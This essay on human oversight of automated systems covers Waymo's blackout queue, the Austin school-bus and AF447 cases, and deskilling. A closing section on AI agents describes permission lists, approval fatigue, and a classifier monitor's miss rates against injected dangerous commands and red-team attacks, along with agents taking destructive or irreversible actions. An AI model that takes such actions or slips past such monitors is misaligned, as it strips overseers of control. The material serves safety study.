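If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars sent one help request an hour, workers would receive 50 requests a minute. At 30 seconds per request, an average of 25 workers would be busy. If the requests were independent of one another, the number of busy workers would have a standard deviation of √25 = 5. A team of 40 would nearly always have someone free, and a team of 70 would seem much larger than necessary.

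A power cut breaks the assumption that cars need help independently of one another, because hundreds need it at the same time for the same reason. Demand on ordinary days doesn't predict such a surge. A manager could study a year of those days, find that the queue had never held more than a few cars, and wrongly conclude that she could safely reduce the team.

If each worker can answer four requests in two minutes, a company would need 200 workers to answer 800 simultaneous requests in that time, 130 more than Waymo had on duty. At $20 an hour, the extra 130 would cost about $23 million a year, and nearly all of them would be idle nearly all the time. On-call workers would be cheaper but would arrive too late for the first wave of requests. In San Francisco, however, the lights had been going dark for five hours before the queue formed, which left time to call people in. Bilal Mahmood, the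 city supervisor who called the hearing, said that Waymo needs to be able to expand to a much larger workforce in emergencies.

Better cars can make such a surge worse. Suppose new software halves the number of ordinary requests, and the company halves its team to 35. Passengers would notice no difference on a normal day, but 800 requests in a blackout would take more than 11 minutes to clear instead of under six. In its filing, Waymo argues against a fixed response time for customer support, partly on the ground that staffing may change as cars learn to handle more without people. That is reasonable for average demand, but the number of people a city needs in a blackout depends on which blackout situations the cars still need help with.

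### A wrong answer in Austin

Adding workers shortens a queue but does not ensure that their answers are right. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), preliminary findings from the US accident investigator, reports that a vehicle with an automated driving system passed it.

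An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

The car had escalated the right case with the right question, and its fallback of standing still was safe, but the worker's wrong answer led it to commit a violation. The NTSB's preliminary findings give no reason for that answer. Markey's office asks whether the worker held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old pictures, but neither explanation fits well. The worker was in Michigan, and only Waymo's overseas workers lack US licences. The bus was still displaying its stop arms when the car moved off, so a picture delayed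 by a fraction of a second would have shown them just as clearly.

All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. To do that, a car has to weigh the advice against its own evidence. Suppose the car puts the chance of a school bus with active signals at 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, and workers give the wrong answer 2 per cent of the time. A "No" from a worker multiplies the odds by 0.02 ÷ 0.98, which leaves

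9 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.18,

or a 16 per cent chance that children are about to cross. A car that used this calculation would stay where it was and ask someone else. If a second worker independently gave the same answer, the chance would fall to about 0.4 per cent, though by less if both had judged the same unclear picture.

A second opinion also takes up a second worker, so if every request needed two answers, the team of 70 could clear only 70 requests a minute. A company might therefore reserve second opinions for questions where a wrong answer could kill someone, and let one worker decide whether a car may go around a parked van.

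### What the car does while it waits

Standing still was the right fallback in Austin, but it was wrong in San Francisco, where it held up an ambulance. Pulling over when the right action is unclear can also go wrong, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows.

A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked hard, but it ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began its standard response of pulling out of traffic. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually stopped operating, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

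Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because a stopped car in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look. The Cruise robotaxi could not do that, and it moved off within seconds, before a remote worker could have studied the scene. Cruise recalled its 950 cars the following month and changed the software so they would stay put after similar crashes.

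When a car cannot continue, it should reach a stable state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Smith has campaigned for the industry to add a minimum standard to its definition, so that a company could not count a pause in a busy lane as a minimal risk condition. He argues that a car that simply stops in traffic to wait for help, as no human driver would, should arguably rank as level 3 on the industry's scale of automation. Waymo describes its cars as level 4, which requires a vehicle to be able to reach a safe stop without a person's help.

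Aurora's driverless trucks have a fallback of this kind. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Markey's office objects to such assurances because they hold only if the vehicle can get off the road without the guidance it is waiting for. A fallback also has to work without a phone signal. Smith points out that no number of workers could have helped if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications.

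The best fallback depends partly on how long the answer will take. Suppose pulling over delays a passenger by an extra four minutes, while waiting in the lane holds up ten people in the vehicles behind. Waiting is better only if the answer comes within 4 ÷ 10 of a minute, or 24 seconds. The car should therefore wait on a normal day, but in a blackout with a queue of several minutes it should pull over if it can safely reach a space at the kerb. If the system sent each car its expected wait, the car could choose between the two, though 800 cars might not all find a space.

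### Fewer requests, a better order or an earlier stop

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of questions its cars ask. Staff can now mark a region as having a power cut, so cars inside it no longer need to ask about each dark signal. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo director who told the hearing that cars at such lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". One person's decision can thus replace hundreds of separate answers. In the queue model, reducing the share of signals at which cars ask from 100 to 10 per cent cuts the number of standing cars from 520 to 20.

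The remedy works because so many of the requests had the same cause and, usually, the same answer, but it removes whatever protection the individual checks provided. If workers would have refused one crossing in a thousand, dropping the check for 7,000 crossings would allow seven that they would have stopped. The wider rule also covers only the event it was written for. SFMTA's filing mentions earthquakes, gas leaks and burning buildings, which could close streets and block evacuation routes as well as darken signals. A rule for dark traffic lights would not help a car identify a failed bridge.

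A priority queue helps with events that nobody foresaw. Of 800 waiting cars, perhaps 40 are blocking an emergency vehicle or a busy junction. If workers take requests in random order, those 40 wait nearly three minutes on average. If those cars go first, 70 workers can answer all of them in 30 seconds, and the others wait at most about 17 seconds longer. Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a car stuck behind another wastes the worker's time because the car still cannot move, while answering the one at the front may release the whole line.

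When many cars stall at once, it is hard to know which is most urgent. A stalled car may not detect an ambulance three vehicles back, but the ambulance crew knows the car is there, so the crew's call needs to go to the top of the queue. On 20 December, those calls were on hold. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since given its hotline staff more training and set up a triage system for operational problems.

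Suspending the service limits the number of cars that can get stuck only if it happens early. Waymo stopped taking rides about 55 minutes after the surge began. Its staff told the hearing that Waymo had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had proved too optimistic. When the service was suspended, hundreds of cars might still have had to drive through the blackout to a depot. If 800 cars each crossed five dark signals on the way and sent a request at each one, the 4,000 additional requests would occupy 70 workers for 29 minutes. The city's reports peaked in the two hours after the suspension.

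Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which is in effect a control chart for the number of escalations. If these requests normally average four a minute and arrive independently, the standard deviation is two, so a limit three standard deviations above the average would be ten. An alert at that level could reach a manager while the workers still had plenty of capacity. The manager could then mark the outage, call in more staff or stop sending cars into the area, without having to guess how long the power would be off.

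### The rules of 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local officials may also declare an emergency zone electronically, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the message. The rules set licensing and training standards for remote workers, require data on immobilised vehicles, and let the department limit a company's fleet size or operating area when public safety requires it.

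The 30-second limit addresses the worst delay of the power cut, in which a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on one call, but it applies only to calls from people, not requests from cars. A company could meet it by hiring more hotline staff and still leave its cars waiting in a long queue. The order to clear a zone may also fail, since a car that cannot get past a dark signal without an answer may be unable to leave. A limit on fleet size restricts the queue more directly by capping the number of cars that can send requests at once.

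Texas tightened its rules in the same year, after robotaxis blocked emergency crews there. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the state will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. San Francisco had asked California's regulators for more demanding plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in exercises with the city's emergency services. These exercises could reveal a shortage of workers that would not be apparent on an ordinary day.

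Another California law, Senate Bill 1246, lets local authorities penalise a company whose cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $10,000 and adds that companies must provide stronger operator support from 2028. Of the three blocked emergency responses that San Francisco documented in December, only the ambulance's 40-minute delay clearly exceeded the 30-minute limit. A $10,000 fine would not by itself justify spending $23 million a year on extra workers, but it could help justify an alert, a priority line for fire crews or an earlier decision to suspend the service.

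## What does a person need in order to take over well?

A company can send an escalated case to a worker and still get a bad answer, as Waymo did at the school bus in Austin. That worker only had to answer yes or no. Someone who takes over a running process has to work out what has gone wrong and then control the process herself, often after months without having to intervene.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

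*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, explains why taking over well is so hard. Designers may automate a process because they consider its human operators unreliable, then leave those operators whatever tasks the designers could not automate. These include the hardest tasks, and automation makes people worse at them.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few adjustments and have it settle smoothly, while a beginner over-corrects and makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years only monitoring a screen may perform like a beginner when she takes over. If the process starts to swing, she can't easily tell whether the cause is faulty equipment or her own adjustments.

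Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Many of the people who supervised automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants depended on these manual skills, which later operators would never acquire.

She also pointed out that good decisions depend on knowing what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who answers an urgent alarm has to act before gaining this knowledge.

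Asking a person to watch the process all day doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Better automation makes the shortage of practice worse. If the bolt plant's gauge fails once a month, the engineer deals with 12 failures a year. If a better gauge fails once in five years, she may have forgotten her training by the first failure. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She based her argument on other people's studies rather than her own experiments, and her points about manual skills apply more to pilots than to people who review cases on a screen.

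### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

The aircraft measured its airspeed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them at 35,000 feet, and the measured speeds no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". Under normal law, computers prevent a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift (a stall). The form of alternate law in force that night had no such protection, and the controls responded differently when the aircraft rolled to one side.

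The captain had left for a rest eight minutes earlier. Of the two co-pilots in the cockpit, the less experienced one was flying.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The flying pilot says "I have the controls" and soon raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display becomes valid again |
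| 44 seconds | After requests to descend, the flying pilot has lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft is still climbing |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins; the flying pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree again |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops within seconds; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
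| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The climb was more dangerous than the false speeds. The aircraft rose about 3,000 feet, or 900 metres. If an aircraft flying at 240 metres a second simply exchanges speed for height, its new speed is

√(240² − 2 × 9.8 × 900) ≈ 200 metres a second,

a loss of one sixth. Drag slowed this one further, and the displayed speed fell from about 275 knots to 185. In air that thin, the wings could not hold it up at that speed.

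The aircraft's computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but no message on the crew's display identified the problem. The messages listed its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. One gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which could have suggested that the main danger was flying too fast. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. Guidance lines on the pilots' displays disappeared and came back, and at times directed the pilot to raise the nose.

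The stall warning was misleading. Below 60 knots, the system treated its measurements of the wings' angle to the air as invalid and silenced the warning, even though the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the flying pilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The captain arrived in the middle of this, without having seen how it began, and had less than three minutes to understand it. Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves at least 15 minutes for a process that was running normally.

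BEA found from the recorders that neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning or called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Training records showed that they had never practised flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. It is less certain why the flying pilot kept raising the nose. BEA suggests that he may have followed the guidance lines, believed the aircraft was too fast or still wanted to climb out of the cloud, but he never explained what he was trying to do.

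The co-pilots had no training in the skill they needed that night, so BEA's evidence fits a lack of training better than a loss of skill, which is how writers on automation often explain the crash. Other crews might also have struggled. In earlier incidents with faulty speed readings, nearly all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, and BEA found no sign that any had used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed.

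In May 2026, Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists among the faults Airbus's failure to provide a message explaining the malfunction in the first seconds, and Air France's inadequate training. BEA had also named the missing display and the lack of training among the factors behind the crash. The ruling is therefore closer to the crash report than Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) suggests. The article describes a gulf between the two and says the report focused mainly on the pilots.

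The court and BEA disagree on whether the crew could still have saved the aircraft. The court cites experts who thought it was recoverable at 35,000 feet. BEA thought it was "doubtless already too late" when the captain returned, at about that height. Both companies are appealing the ruling, and Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that it contradicts a dismissal of the case in 2019 and an acquittal in 2023.

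### Does skill fade when software helps?

A study of colonoscopy tests more directly whether people lose a skill they once had. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) examined how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

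The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

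*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the colonoscopies were not randomly assigned to the two periods. The season or the mix of patients could therefore explain some of the fall. Patients aged 60 or over, for example, had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The colonoscopy study adjusted for age and sex and still found the odds of detection 31 per cent lower after the software arrived, but it could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

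A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again, and counted the patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
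|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but the part they kept almost disappears once the analysis allows for differences between the doctors. The three with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of this group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of a detection after the software's removal were between 24 per cent lower and 12 per cent higher than at the start. The lower end corresponds to a detection rate of about 23 per cent, so the trial can't rule out a fall of five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software had not helped these doctors, and they may never have depended on it.

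Software may also affect people differently if they learn with it from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who had learned with it did better in later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors. The evidence on lost skill is therefore mixed. All the doctors in these studies kept doing colonoscopies, so the studies provide little evidence about someone who has done nothing by hand for years.

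### How long does it take to regain control?

In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers took to take over from a self-driving car. They tested 26 people in a simulator, in calm traffic. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

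A car at 70 miles an hour covers about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and 800 metres in 26 seconds. If a carmaker gave drivers who were reading six seconds' warning, the typical time, about half of them would not yet have taken control when it ran out. The study measured only how quickly people took the controls. The pilot of flight 447 took them within seconds but never understood what the aircraft was doing.

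### What to give the person who takes over

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can reduce a system's risks only if she can change what happens, knows enough about the situation, controls her own actions and wants to do the job properly. These conditions come from philosophical argument, and the evidence for practical measures for meeting them varies.

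A person needs enough time to take over. Simulator studies can measure how much, so this requirement has good experimental support. Bainbridge's advice depends on how quickly the process can go wrong. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should stop by itself. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. In between, people can gain time with a response they have practised until it needs little thought. The bolt plant is an easy case, because the system can set lots aside until the engineer arrives.

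A person taking over needs a display that shows the reason for the alarm. At the bolt plant, an alarm could come with a graph of the last 30 readings and a note that the rise began with the second lot of the morning. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend displaying each reading alongside past and expected values. Their example is a marathon runner whose slow resting heartbeat keeps setting off a hospital alarm. A nurse who can see the runner's normal rate knows at once that the limit is wrong for this patient. For complex and uncertain situations, Jalaeian and colleagues prefer always-visible graphs over pop-up icons.

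The 14 guidelines draw on 120 articles and were revised with 21 practitioners, but the study did not test whether people take over better with such displays. In the child protection trial in Colorado, injuries fell when social workers saw a risk score, which supports giving people useful information. The trial did not test explaining to people why a system had called them.

To take over well, a person needs regular practice. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or using a simulator if that is impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommends teaching general strategies for extreme situations instead of set responses. The flight 447 exercises also suggest that some drills should come as a surprise. The bolt plant could slip a batch of thick bolts into production without warning the engineer and tell her afterwards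 that it was a drill. If she thought the computer had really failed, she might stop trusting it, which is why Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing the failure rate. The colonoscopy studies measured what happens after people rely on software, but none of them compared different amounts of practice.

*Authority to act.* Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. An engineer who needs a manager's signature to hold a lot has a similar problem if the manager is asleep. But the experimental evidence does not favour unlimited authority. Vending workers did better when they could override only two products per machine. Sterz and colleagues also describe research in which people were more accurate on some tasks when they had to choose from a model's shortlist, which contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability. Like the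 shortened lists for drone operators, these shortlists can leave out the right answer when conditions change.

*No penalty for a justified intervention.* Suppose stopping the press costs the plant $100 and letting a real fault continue costs $1,000. The plant wants the engineer to stop it whenever the chance of a fault, p, is above 10 per cent. If she also expects a reprimand for each false alarm and dislikes it as much as losing $400, she stops the press only when

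1,000 × p > 100 + 400 × (1 − p), or p > 36 per cent.

She will therefore let the press run when there is a 30 per cent chance of a fault, although the plant would want it stopped. Her manager can avoid this by judging each stop on what she knew at the time. The bail judges became more lenient when a system recommended leniency, which is indirect evidence that expected blame affects decisions. But none of the experiments described here removed a penalty to see whether people intervened better.

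### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these needs into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely with a stop button or similar control. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

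Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, a practice schedule, or rules for how an employer should treat someone whose intervention turns out to be unnecessary.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

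### Can an overseer end up with only the blame?

Critics object that a legal duty to have a human overseer can give a company someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article that discusses flight 447. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and in her comparison the nearest human operator protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame. Suppose a recruiter has to approve 1,400 automated rejections in an eight-hour day, with about 20 seconds for each and only a score to look at. If the system rejected people unfairly, her employer can point out that she approved every rejection.

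One reply draws on Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a person is morally responsible only if she has real power over the outcome, enough knowledge, and control of her own actions. In their view, effective oversight requires the same things. The recruiter lacks at least the knowledge, so she should not take the blame, and her employer can't claim that she was overseeing the system effectively. Articles 14 and 26 also place their duties on the developer and the employer, so the recruiter's 20 seconds would be evidence against the company.

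In the flight 447 ruling, a court reasoned similarly under French criminal law. Air France and Airbus had blamed the pilots. The court rejected the claim that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash and held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). SNPL's *Crash du vol AF447*, a statement by the French pilots' union, welcomed the decision and called it unacceptable to make the pilots alone bear responsibility.

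But the ruling came 17 years after the crash, and the appeal may overturn it. An overseer could lose her job long before a court examines what power she had. She would be in a stronger position if the system recorded, for every case, how long she had, what her screen displayed and which actions she could take.

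## How do AI agents decide when to ask a person?

Someone who supervises an AI agent may have to interrupt her own work dozens of times to approve different commands, whereas a recruiter who approves 1,400 rejections a day answers the same question every time.

An *AI agent* is a model, usually a language model, that pursues a goal by using software tools in a series of steps. The model receives the goal and a description of the tools, and produces a request to use one of them, such as a request to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model produces its next request. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or something stops it.

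The bolt plant's rule makes one decision per lot, and a wrong verdict on one lot does not alter the next. An agent's actions change the files and systems it works on, so it may take forty more steps on top of a mistake. Long tasks also give it more chances to make one. If each action independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing damage, the chance of damage somewhere in a task of 100 actions is

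1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095,

or nearly one in ten.

### Permission lists

A *permission list* restricts an agent's option set by sorting actions into those it may take freely, those that need a person's approval and those it may not take at all. Suppose the bolt plant's office tells an agent to clear duplicate invoices out of a folder and check that the plant owes nobody money. Its list is short:

| Action | Permission |
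|---|---|
| Read a file or write a new one | Allowed |
| Delete a file | Needs approval |
| Send a payment | Forbidden |

An agent reads 400 invoices without interrupting anyone. It finds 30 apparent duplicates and asks a clerk whether it may delete them. She sees that two of them are separate orders for the same amount and approves deleting the other 28. The agent also finds an unpaid $900 invoice that is due today. It cannot pay invoices, so it reports this one to the clerk. Reporting it is worthwhile because she can pay it, even if she knows no more about the invoice than the agent does.

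If the clerk has gone home, the agent can only read and write. The duplicates can wait until morning without harm, but the invoice will be overdue by then.

A list of banned actions is most reliable when the software that runs the tools enforces it. An agent with no payment tool and no other route to the bank cannot send money, whatever text the model produces. If the ban appears only in the model's instructions, it works only as long as the model follows them.

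Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, was built around such a list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default under which the agent asks before it runs commands or modifies files. Mboizi's *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (2026) notes that it can generally read files without asking. Users can add rules, and a broad rule can undo the rest of the list. Someone tired of approving small Python programs may allow all Python programs, including ones that delete files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands, and that many of these rules in practice allowed almost anything.

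### What should make an agent ask?

With a permission list, an agent decides whether to ask a person based on the type of action. This rule is easy to check and explain, but the same action can become more dangerous while the agent works. For example, an agent may have permission to upload code to a shared store that only colleagues can see. If someone later makes the store public, the agent's next upload will publish the company's code, and the list will still allow it because the type of action has not changed.

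An agent can instead ask before taking any action that it could not undo, since a person can still repair a reversible mistake after finding it later. However, whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file is permanent if last night's backup failed. Similarly, the command programmers use to return a project to its last saved version is harmless unless someone has unsaved work, which it erases. Anthropic now has its software check for unsaved work before the agent runs such a command.

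An agent can also ask when it is uncertain, which amounts to applying Chow's rule to every action. If a question costs $2 of the clerk's time and a wrong deletion costs $10 to reverse, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 80 per cent. If the backup has failed and the mistake would cost $1,000, the threshold rises to 99.8 per cent. An agent that is 95 per cent sure should delete the file in the first case and ask in the second. Without information about the backup, it will choose wrongly in one of them. It can also be confident about an instruction that has gone out of date. If the clerk writes "delete last year's drafts" on 31 December and the agent reaches that step after midnight, it may delete the wrong year's drafts without asking.

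A developer can also have a second model judge the risk of each action. This model can consider things that a list leaves out, such as what the user asked for and where a file is going. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a version in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which sends requests to cross a boundary to a separate reviewing agent. But Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that risky actions may still get through when the user's intention is ambiguous or there is too little context about the surroundings. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out the test servers, and a colleague moves a customer's data onto one of them an hour later. If nobody records the move where either model can find it, both will treat the server as disposable.

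In each of these examples, the permission or judgement was sound when the task began. An agent can reduce the problem by rechecking its surroundings just before it acts, as Anthropic's software does with unsaved work, but someone has to think of that check in advance.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its models, published in February 2026, found that people hand over more control as they gain experience (reprinted in The Greek Courier, *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions about 20 per cent of the time, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions.

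Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent among people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted especially during complex tasks. A person who has switched approvals off can stop a bad step only by interrupting, so the higher rate is weak evidence that experienced users are more vigilant. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others at the start.

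Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand of the agent's turns lengthened from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) summarises the study as finding that the time agents worked alone nearly doubled in three months, but this is true only of the longest turns. Most supervision of this agent still consists of short exchanges, in which the person has a fair idea of what the agent is doing.

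When Claude Code asked for approval, people nearly always gave it. Resilient Cyber cites an approval rate of 93 per cent, and by August Anthropic put it at 97 per cent, although the people who still saw the prompts may have changed by then. People rejected whole plans more often, turning down 39 per cent of those the agent presented.

Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The rate alone cannot establish that, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if that many were fine. People may also reject plans for reasons of taste that rarely apply to a single command.

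Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on a programming task in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention is usually called *approval fatigue*. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so people at work may do better, but the lack of risk doesn't easily explain the decline within a session.

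### What a routine approval is worth

Fatigue reduces the value of an approval to anyone who relies on it. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous and the person approves 99 per cent of the safe ones. Before she answers, the chance of danger is 1 per cent. After she approves, it depends on how many dangerous requests she catches:

| Share of dangerous requests she catches | Chance of danger after she approves |
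|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10% |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 0.84% |
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 0.96% |

An attentive reviewer's approval makes an action ten times safer. Approval at the end of a long session makes it almost no safer, but the log records both approvals the same way.

Each request is also less informative when the agent asks about more harmless actions. If it asks about 100 actions and one is dangerous, each request has a 1 per cent chance of being the dangerous one, so the person has little reason to read it closely. If it asks about only ten, including the dangerous one, the chance rises to 10 per cent. At ten seconds each, 100 requests take nearly 17 minutes to review, enough time to spend 100 seconds on each of ten. This works only if the method used to filter out the other 90 requests keeps the dangerous one.

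### Letting a second model answer

Anthropic's remedy was to have a second model, a classifier, answer most approval requests. In *auto mode*, which became the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans in August 2026, the classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

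Handing control to a person after three blocks in a row works like a run rule on a control chart. If the classifier wrongly blocked one harmless action in 100, independently each time, it would block three given harmless actions about once in a million. Three blocks in a row therefore usually mean that the task has run into a real obstacle or that the agent keeps trying the same thing. The person who takes over may not have looked at the session for the past hour.

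Anthropic gave the classifier the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers. Its published counts imply the following results:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier caught 937 commands, or 89 per cent, and missed 116. The testers refused only six of those 116, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to 943. People who saw fewer prompts might have caught more of them, but the experiment did not include that condition.

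A classifier could catch all 1,053 by blocking everything, so its effect on harmless work matters too. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions include a block, which suggests that the classifier does not interrupt most work. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode included serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of that gap.

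Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. The classifier at first missed 12 per cent of these attacks. It missed 7 per cent after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public, which suggests that some of the earlier misses came from missing information rather than poor judgement.

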